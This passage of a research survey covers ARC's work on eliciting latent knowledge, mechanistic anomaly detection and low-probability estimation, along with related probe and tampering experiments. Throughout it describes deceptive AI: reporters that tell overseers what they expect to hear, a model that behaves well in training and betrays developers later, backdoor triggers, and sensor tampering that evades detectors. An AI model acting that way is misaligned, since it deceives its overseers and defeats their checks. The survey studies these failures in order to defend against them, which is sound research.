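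Another dispute was about the rules. A contestant wanted to train the predictor to use concepts that researchers can recognise when they examine it. ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered this, because a predictor restricted to human concepts may perform worse than an unrestricted one. The contestant replied that this objection seemed to apply to ARC's own penalties too, because if a human simulator is simpler and faster, every penalty pushes training towards something slower. The contestant asked why pushing the predictor towards familiar concepts was worse.

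ARC answered that the two costs differ in size. Training a reporter might cost 10% as much as training the predictor, so doubling that cost would bring it only to 20%. Changing how the predictor thinks could cost far more, since the predictor may be good because of its unfamiliar concepts. Christiano added that the contestant would have to show that for any alien model there is a comprehensible one that performs equally well. The answer is consistent with ARC's aims, but ARC hoped for the 10% figure and had not measured it. A developer willing to accept a weaker predictor could still prefer the contestant's plan.

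After the contest, an ARC researcher wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick, but had not revealed any fundamental obstacle. The researcher put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

### Too many ways to be right

A critic with a background in logic argued that the human simulator was only one of many bad reporters. In the critic's view, training a reporter means searching for a dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor's network and makes the labellers' answers true. Usually many dictionaries do this. One might link "diamond" to the part that represents eggs, as long as that part matches the one for diamonds in every case anyone has checked.

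The number of interpretations that fit the training labels doubles with each state the labels don't cover. Suppose a predictor has just five yes-or-no variables, and therefore 32 possible states. A word like "stolen" divides those states into two groups. If the training episodes cover 20 of the states, the labels fix the word's meaning there and leave 12 states open. That means $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different meanings fit every label, and only one of them is the meaning people had in mind.

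More data and a preference for simple dictionaries will remove most of the accidental matches. The critic worried mainly about a reporter that builds its dictionary to fit the answers labellers would give. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, and logicians have methods for constructing one. A reporter could work out what the labellers would say and construct an interpretation of the predictor that makes it true. The reporter would be translating, in a sense, but would still tell people only what they already believed.

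In practice such a reporter behaves much like a human simulator, so it adds little to the list of dangers. But it does show that a reporter can use the predictor's network for every answer without its answers matching what the network represents. The critic wanted to train reporters on the work of people who study the insides of networks, and to trace each concept from its first appearance in training, much as the history of a name helps to fix what it refers to. The critic also accused ARC of seeking the truth about the vault when it needed only the predictor's beliefs. That charge is weaker, because ARC's formal statement already accepts an honest mistake.

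### What feedback on behaviour can't guarantee

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalised the tie between the two reporters in a proof that correct labels don't guarantee an honest agent. They define an agent as a rule that takes any situation $\sigma$ and returns a way of behaving. An agent is "robustly capable" on a set $\mathcal{S}$ of situations if its behaviour earns the highest expected score in each of them. In one of their examples, a model labels programs as correct or faulty. An engineer's judgements are right for every program in training, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in some others.

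The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. It is always right on the training circumstances $\mathcal{S}$ and wrong in at least one case outside them.
- Training is indifferent, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, each question asks for the value of one of them, and the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes.

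Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $D$ the agent's answer and $E$ the evaluator's. The proof compares two goals. Under the honest goal $U$, the agent scores 1 if $D$ is the most probable value of $Y$ given what it has observed. Under the other goal, $\tilde{U}$, it scores 1 if $D = E$.

1. In training, the evaluator's answer is always also the most probable one, so the same behaviour is best for both goals.
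2. Take an agent that has an accurate picture of the world and pursues $\tilde{U}$ everywhere. By the first step, it is also robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$ under $U$, so training may produce it.
3. In some case outside training, the most probable value is $y^*$ and the evaluator says $y_E$. The agent answers $y_E$, although its own picture of the world favours $y^*$.

The theorem applies to any evaluator, including a team of people with AI assistants, as long as that evaluator would be wrong somewhere outside training. It therefore supports ARC's claim that better oversight alone can't guarantee honesty. But the result follows largely from the assumption of indifference, because if training can't distinguish two agents, it may return the wrong one.

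Economists have ways to make people reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works on bidders whose goals are fixed and who receive the object if they win. In ELK, training must shape the goal itself, so that the model stays honest after the rewards stop.

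The theorem doesn't cover ARC's penalties, but ARC had itself described counterexamples to them. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internals, because its framework defines agents entirely by their behaviour. Examining the network could distinguish two agents that behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to provide feedback. ARC had by then turned from penalising reporters to explaining models. Interpretability feedback would need its own guarantee. If a tool could identify honest computation only in familiar cases, a dishonest model could pass in training and its later behaviour could go undetected. Training against the tool might also favour the obfuscated reporters that ARC had described in 2022.

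## From training a reporter to explaining the model

For every penalty ARC tried on the reporter, it could describe a dishonest reporter that might score as well as an honest one. During 2022, ARC shifted from choosing a training loss to studying the predictor itself. A trained network's output is fully determined by its input, its weights (a fixed set of numbers), and a fixed procedure for combining them. ARC hoped to work out why the predictor predicts that the diamond is safe in ordinary cases, then check whether the same explanation holds in a new case. This plan doesn't require training a model to answer questions.

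### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Christiano described the plan in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which reports joint work with Xu. The plan starts from a set of episodes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. In the predictor's forecasts for these episodes, millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, and that image is consistent across camera angles and from one frame to the next. Christiano wanted an explanation, $\pi$, of this pattern that refers only to the predictor's weights and the inputs it receives.

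The explanation would differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that persists. A more complex one might simulate physics, in which case the image stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the physics-based predictor still forecasts an unchanging picture, but the atoms have changed, so $\pi$ no longer applies. The picture is stable because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, it no longer records light from the pedestal, and $\pi$ fails again. Christiano thought $\pi$ would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. If a robber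 could act so that the diamond stayed on camera for the normal reason, Christiano found it plausible to say that the robber hadn't stolen it.

ARC calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let $f(x)$ measure some feature of the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it forecasts a safe-looking diamond, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be the average over the training episodes. For a new input $x^*$, the method has to determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the causes that explain the variation in training. How strange the input looks therefore doesn't determine whether it passes.

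The owner learns less from this detector than from an honest reporter, because it can show only that the diamond appears on camera for some new reason, not where the diamond is. But ARC had already restricted ELK to questions of roughly this kind, and developers can use the detector without foreseeing how the model might deceive them. Filan introduced a 2023 interview with Xu by asking whether anyone could detect bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

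Christiano hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment. A video predictor might, for example, want to maximise the number of paperclips. In training it predicts accurately in order to survive, so its outputs vary with its beliefs about the world. Once deployed, it starts giving false predictions to help a robot rebellion, and its outputs now vary with its strategy. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but the outputs vary for different reasons. If a detector flagged the change, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano acknowledged that this might not be enough where even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic.

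He also proposed small test problems. One uses the Game of Life on a 100 by 100 grid, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, takes 200 steps to get from one sensor to the other. In training, whenever the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. The detector has to flag a case in which two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart. Another test uses a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The detector has to recognise an input containing the trigger as an attack.

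### Explanations that fall short of proof

All of this depends on what counts as an explanation. A mathematical proof would be safest, but Christiano didn't expect anyone to prove that a complicated predictor's weights make it predict that objects persist. ARC looked instead to the informal arguments mathematicians use when they lack a proof. Many of these treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu tried to turn this habit into exact rules in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

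The standard example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If $n$ being prime told us nothing about $n+2$, both would be prime with probability

$$\frac{1}{\ln x} \times \frac{1}{\ln x} = \frac{1}{(\ln x)^2}.$$

Near a billion, $\ln x$ is about 20.7, so roughly one number in 430 should begin a pair. Adding up the chances for every number below a billion gives about 2.6 million pairs. The total grows without limit as the range grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many pairs.

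The two events aren't independent. If $n$ is an odd prime, $n+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. Correcting for every prime in this way multiplies the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives 3.425 million pairs. The actual number is 3,424,506.

A heuristic explanation in ARC's sense works similarly. It starts from a default guess and improves as someone points out structure the guess left out, but structure found later could always overturn it. For a neural network, the default might treat the neurons as independent, and the explanation would add the relationships that matter. ARC expects some of these explanations to be as large as the network and just as unreadable. A program would use them to make estimates, so no person would have to understand them.

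ARC also assumes that surprising facts have reasons, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. ARC's version also requires that the explanation be not much longer than the statement of the fact. In the worst case, a dangerous model could go undetected if even one kind of behaviour had no such explanation.

Even if every behaviour has an explanation, someone still has to find it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats this as an ordinary search problem once there is a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one. In November 2022 ARC had not finalised either, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible.

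### Failures too rare to sample

By its 2024 overview, ARC was "no longer pursuing" most of the ELK report's approaches. It wanted to use explanations of models for ELK and for alignment robustness, which means keeping a model that behaves well in training behaving well when its inputs change. Detecting a change in the model's mechanism might help with both. ARC had also added a second tool, low-probability estimation, mainly for robustness.

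Suppose developers have a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, but can test a model on only $N = 10{,}000$ inputs, and they see no catastrophe. The true probability $p$ of a catastrophe might be one in 100,000, which would mean about 10,000 catastrophes over a billion uses, or one in a trillion, which would probably mean none. When $p$ is small, an estimate from $N$ samples has an expected squared error of about $p/N$. Always guessing zero has a squared error of $p^2$, so sampling does worse than guessing zero once $p$ falls below $1/N$.

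Knowing the structure of a model can make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one in a million inputs, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Finding this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

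The answer can be badly wrong if the assumption of independence fails. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considers a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each trait appears in 2 prompts out of 10,000, independence puts the chance of all three at $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. If the traits always occurred together, the chance would be 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so studying the weights may not reveal it.

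ARC's first empirical paper, in 2024, tested low-probability estimation on small transformers, the kind of network used for language models. The researchers estimated how often a model would produce a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). According to ARC, the model always produced the token it scored highest. One group of methods fitted a simple probability distribution to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then extrapolated to the rare output. The other group, importance sampling, favoured inputs likely to produce that output and corrected the estimate for this bias.

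Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. That was a poor result for ARC, because heuristic explanations had inspired the methods that did worse. ARC pointed out that searching for bad inputs must still fail in some theoretical cases, since a model could have a trigger that nobody can find. But the experiment didn't show that ARC's methods would do better in those cases.

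### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite standard. It wanted to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as efficiently as someone could by running it on random inputs. It called the belief that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. For any type of network $M$, the principle claims that there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ of the following kind. Whatever the network's parameters $\theta$, some explanation $\pi$, at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$, lets $\mathbb{G}$ meet three conditions for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

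1. $\mathbb{G}$ takes about as long as running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2 \, \text{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$, the expected squared error of an average over that many random inputs.
3. $\mathbb{G}$ is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 runs in the time those runs would take.

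This version has a loophole, because the explanation could state the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, $c$. The estimator must now do well on average over random values of $c$, and a short explanation can't list an answer for each. Another version requires a program that builds $\pi$ while the network trains, using resources in proportion to those used for training. ARC would accept spending as many resources on the explanation as on the model, and described that as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

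The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. In its 2026 overview, ARC explains it mainly by a prohibition: an estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. The overview illustrates this with the Liouville function $\lambda(i)$, which is $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so $\lambda(12) = -1$ because $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$. The task is to estimate

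$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i),$$

the average over roughly the first billion numbers.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 are $+1$ and 480 are $-1$, for a sum of 40. The two kinds of estimator use that sum differently.

| Estimator | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimate of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| sampling | they resemble the checked ones | 40/1,000 = 0.04 |
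| mechanistic | they average zero, whatever the checked ones showed | 40/2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |

If the values behave like coin flips, their total will typically be around $\sqrt{2^{30}} \approx 33{,}000$ in size, so $S$ will be about 0.00003 in size. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about 0.00003 and the sampling estimate by about 0.04.

The mechanistic estimate assumes that the values average zero and that they are uncorrelated. Mathematicians can prove that the long-run average is zero. According to the overview, the second assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis limits how fast the sum of the values can grow, which is what matters here, but it doesn't establish that the values are fully independent.

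The same rule can also give badly wrong estimates. If a function returns $1$ on every input, an estimator that starts from zero and checks 1,000 inputs will put the average at $1{,}000/2^{30}$, while a sampler will correctly put it at 1. ARC's answer is that there is a reason for a function to be this regular, and that the estimator will get the average right once $\pi$ includes that reason. The rule is useful for safety because a deceptive model may behave perfectly on every test, and a sampler would extrapolate from that to untested inputs. But an estimator that doesn't extrapolate depends entirely on having a good explanation.

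### Networks with random weights

ARC began with randomly weighted networks, which need no explanation because they have not learnt anything. It chose multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. ARC estimated the networks' average output on inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

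For a single neuron, a formula gives the answer. Suppose it adds two independent standard normal inputs with weights 3 and 4. The sum has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and after ReLU its average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{5}{2.507} \approx 1.995,$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary number. Getting within about 0.01 of this by sampling would take around 85,000 inputs.

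In later layers the numbers are no longer normally distributed, and neurons that share inputs are correlated. ARC therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that describes a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Cumulant propagation starts with the input's cumulants and uses each layer's cumulants to calculate the next layer's. The estimate is the output's average. Raising the highest order tracked, $K$, generally makes the estimate more accurate and always takes more computation.

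Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the method matches sampling and beats it for sufficiently wide networks. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Their best algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU.

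They ran the experiments with ReLU, comparing each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples. At a width of 256, their best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version ($K = 4$) did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, the new methods often did worse than sampling, since ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

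The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling could complete only 5,695 runs, too few to estimate probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Their algorithm had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities about 100 times lower than that, and it still beat the other methods for probabilities up to nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. This improves on the 2024 result, but the test used random networks rather than trained language models.

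Developers could also train a network to reduce such an estimate directly. In principle, the network could then learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a network of width 8 learnt to copy a random network of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network stops being random as it learns, so the guarantees no longer hold.

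ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, including random logic problems and the permanents of random matrices. In 2026 ARC opened a contest for better algorithms for random MLPs. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling.

In the contest's first full round, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that round were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with the ratio of depth to width, as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ layers of width $n$, and that ratio was eight times as high in the contest as in their four-layer experiments. For the second round, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide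 and 16 deep, which restores the ratio of those experiments, and said they wanted to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The first round doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a fixed depth and growing width, but it leaves the broader principle without support for deep, narrow networks, where nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling.

### Watching structure form in training

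ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so an estimator that works at the start might continue to work if its explanation of the network is updated after each training step. That update would be the inductive step, and ARC expects it to be much harder. Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants because they are small in a random network, but training can make particular ones important, and the explanation would have to identify them.

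One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. The description would capture what training put into the network and treat the rest as noise. For AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learnt chess, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the network. This description is very short but takes an enormous amount of computation to use. ARC has considered adding longer descriptions that take less time to run.

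ARC wants to watch training because analysing a finished network might not reveal its structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. Scrambled reporters had defeated many proposals in the 2022 contest. If someone scrambled a network's weights in the same way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case, but an observer during training could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

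The full plan would use these records to improve an estimator, estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to supply structure. It says that good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure "a huge red flag". ARC's *AlgZoo*, whose title describes a collection of "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", suggests how much work remains.

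The turn began with mechanistic anomaly detection, which is now an optional part of the plan. According to the overview, nobody has stated it as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many at ARC remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models perform well at all. ARC therefore now works more directly on preventing rare disasters than on eliciting latent knowledge.

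### Objections from a former researcher

Matolcsi had become very sceptical of ARC's plans by the time he left. He explained why in three essays, starting with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). He worried most about a problem that ARC calls empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model, completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of the history of American politics, and no analysis of its weights will explain that history. ARC has to accept some facts of this kind as given. But if it also accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a fact about the data, it has explained nothing that matters for safety.

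Matolcsi also doubted that the search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never find out why the model behaves well. One defender replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since a model learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from others. Matolcsi answered that training only has to produce good predictions, whereas a search for explanations must also reliably uncover scheming, even where that doesn't improve the predictions.

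Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, defended the work with a narrower goal. He thought a well-developed theory of heuristic arguments that works on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. At first he thought this narrower goal might avoid the problem of empirical regularities. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learnt from real data.

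Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. When Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers thought they might have to accept even some facts about computation without explaining them, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. Now they expect to explain everything inside a purely computational system. They would accept only facts about where the data come from, and choose the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts shouldn't adopt it. Christiano also thought ARC no longer needs to choose which behaviours to explain. A single explanation about as large as the network would cover all its structure, and the estimator would work out the unimportant details when someone asked about them.

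The reply answers the question of where to draw the line, at least in outline, by committing ARC to far more than it had promised before. If some learnt behaviour has no explanation of reasonable size, ARC can no longer set it aside as a regularity. Christiano sees this as an advantage because the plan will now succeed or fail sooner. So far, though, the evidence from ARC's estimators comes mostly from random systems, which have no learnt structure to explain. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it.

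Other objections concern how ARC would use an explanation once it had one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a vault whose training episodes never include nanobots. A robber then sends a swarm of them to take the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place, so it is safe, but not for the usual reason. Researchers at ARC agreed that some harmless events would set off false alarms. Matolcsi feared that even a new type of drill might do so, while his colleagues expected only outlandish events to cause them.

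ARC suggested that the detector could tell harmless cases from tampering by removing some of the AI's actions and checking whether the forecast still makes sense. Half-done tampering tends to look incoherent, because one camera will show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The test fails if the robber attacks the cameras too, because an honest AI then has to defend them all, and removing half its actions leaves some cameras showing false footage. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

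He also questioned whether the method would catch a deceptive model. A model that always does whatever gains it the most power behaves well in training and later betrays its developers for the same reason. Christiano's paperclip example assumes that an explanation would separate the model's beliefs from its strategy. Without an exact definition of an anomaly, no one can tell whether a detector would separate the two or treat the betrayal as normal.

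As a test case for low-probability estimation, Matolcsi proposed estimating the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to that ending. ARC usually answered that its estimates needn't be accurate in an absolute sense, only as good as what the model itself knows. Matolcsi never managed to find out what this meant. If it meant the probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, extracting that number is itself a case of ELK.

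He also described a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Nobody can put those factors into a test today, so even a perfect estimator would give misbehavior a negligible probability, and training to reduce that probability would have almost no effect. ARC accepted that it would need more sophisticated methods for such cases. Hilton said the objections that worried him most included small estimates getting "lost in the noise", false alarms, and empirical regularities.

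### Two bets and their odds

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. He sees its work as a backup in case the methods that AI companies now use stop working, and thinks its success depends mainly on two bets.

The first bet is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Physicists who simulate billiard balls and find them gathering on one side of the table may be surprised, but they expect to find out why. Christiano believes that in essentially every such case people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. Nobody can do this for a language model. Researchers can measure how often it solves a certain type of mathematics problem, but they can't calculate that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks that networks differ from other computations only in complexity, and that the first bet is very likely to be right.

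The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of striking patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it could find the explanations too. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second, because an explanation that arrives decades after the discovery still counts, but would not help a developer who needs it by the end of training.

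Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about their behaviour that sampling can't answer. Matolcsi had reported that ARC's researchers usually gave their plans a 10–20% chance, which he thought was much too high. Christiano thinks the odds are good enough to justify the work because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking control. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

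## Experiments on whether models can be made to report what they know

ARC's turn away from amplification rests partly on the premise that a model might learn to answer checkable questions honestly but not uncheckable ones. To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They withhold the answers from the method under test, then use them to score its results. In the case ARC feared, nobody knows the answers, so each experiment only approximates that case, some much more closely than others.

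### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, so that a labeller's mistakes couldn't mislead the method. They supposed that a language model's activations show whether a statement is true, and that truth has a logical structure few other features share. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, then "Are cats mammals? No" is false. Their method feeds the model both versions of each question and fits a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the "yes" and "no" versions are true, the probe minimises the average of

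$$[p^+ - (1-p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe remained above 82%. These examples did not affect most of the models, so the evidence that a probe can be right when its model is wrong came mainly from one model. The researchers used the correct answers only for scoring, which included deciding which end of the probe's scale meant "yes".

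Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the test. For instance, a probe could set $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ whenever the question has an even number of words, and reverse them otherwise. Its loss would be zero, even though it would have learnt nothing about the answer.

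The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also checked which probes training finds. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied the method to whether each review was positive. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and a substantial number of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another test, each prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes recovered Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. With a model tuned to follow instructions, this effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

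The Alice result is a small version of the human simulator problem, since the probe reports what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues could tell this because they knew both the right answer and Alice's opinion. An overseer without the answers would see a confident, consistent probe whether it reported the truth or Alice's opinion.

### Models trained to make mistakes

In the same month, researchers led by the non-profit EleutherAI built models that know the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 of these "quirky" models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the prompt for an addition problem contains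 Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

The main experiment trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. In training, a probe could equally well learn to find the correct answer or to predict what the model will say. The correct answer and the model's answer differ only for Bob, much as ARC's two reporters give different answers only when the vault uses the memory fault.

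Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Bob's answers set a floor of 0.53 and Alice's set a ceiling of 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between them. On questions no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

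This is encouraging, because a simple probe trained only on easy, honest cases found much of the truth in hard, dishonest ones. But Mallen and colleagues had trained every model to give correct answers in Alice's name, so the knowledge was already in a form the model used to answer people. ARC's predictor has no such training. Mallen and colleagues also had the correct answers throughout, and they noted that the experiment isn't practical in fields where human experts really struggle, because nobody could score it.

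Redwood Research modelled another test on ARC's vault. In Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues' *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), short computer programs create a vault with a diamond in it, let a robber and a protector alter the vault, and then measure its greatest shine and hardness and its listed contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and the protector's code rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

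A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is then to train it to detect whether the diamond is really there. The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, the diamond is gone but every measurement indicates that it is present.

Roger and colleagues withheld the true answers from their techniques and used them for scoring. The techniques beat simple baselines on most of the benchmark's four datasets but fell short of the best possible score. A model trained on the true answers did well on the diamond task, so the difficulty lay in eliciting the answer without those labels. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand rather than having an AI devise it. In another dataset, made up of stories about AI systems told to make a profit, the "true" answers were GPT-4's opinions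 of what happened in each story.

### Detecting Bob without his name

Mallen and colleagues had also tried a simple version of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded how probes responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any response far outside that range. This method picked out Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly just noticing that the name wasn't Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob, and tested detectors on names they hadn't seen. In a comparison on one model, Mistral 7B, detection got worse or stayed the same on every set of questions except one. Average AUROC across their detectors, and the best they achieved, varied widely:

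| Questions | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| city populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| tone of a review | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Llama had learnt Bob's mistakes on all four, but the average detector did little better than guessing on the last two. The population questions are a harsh test because Alice's correct answer happened to be "yes" in every training case and "no" in every test case. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

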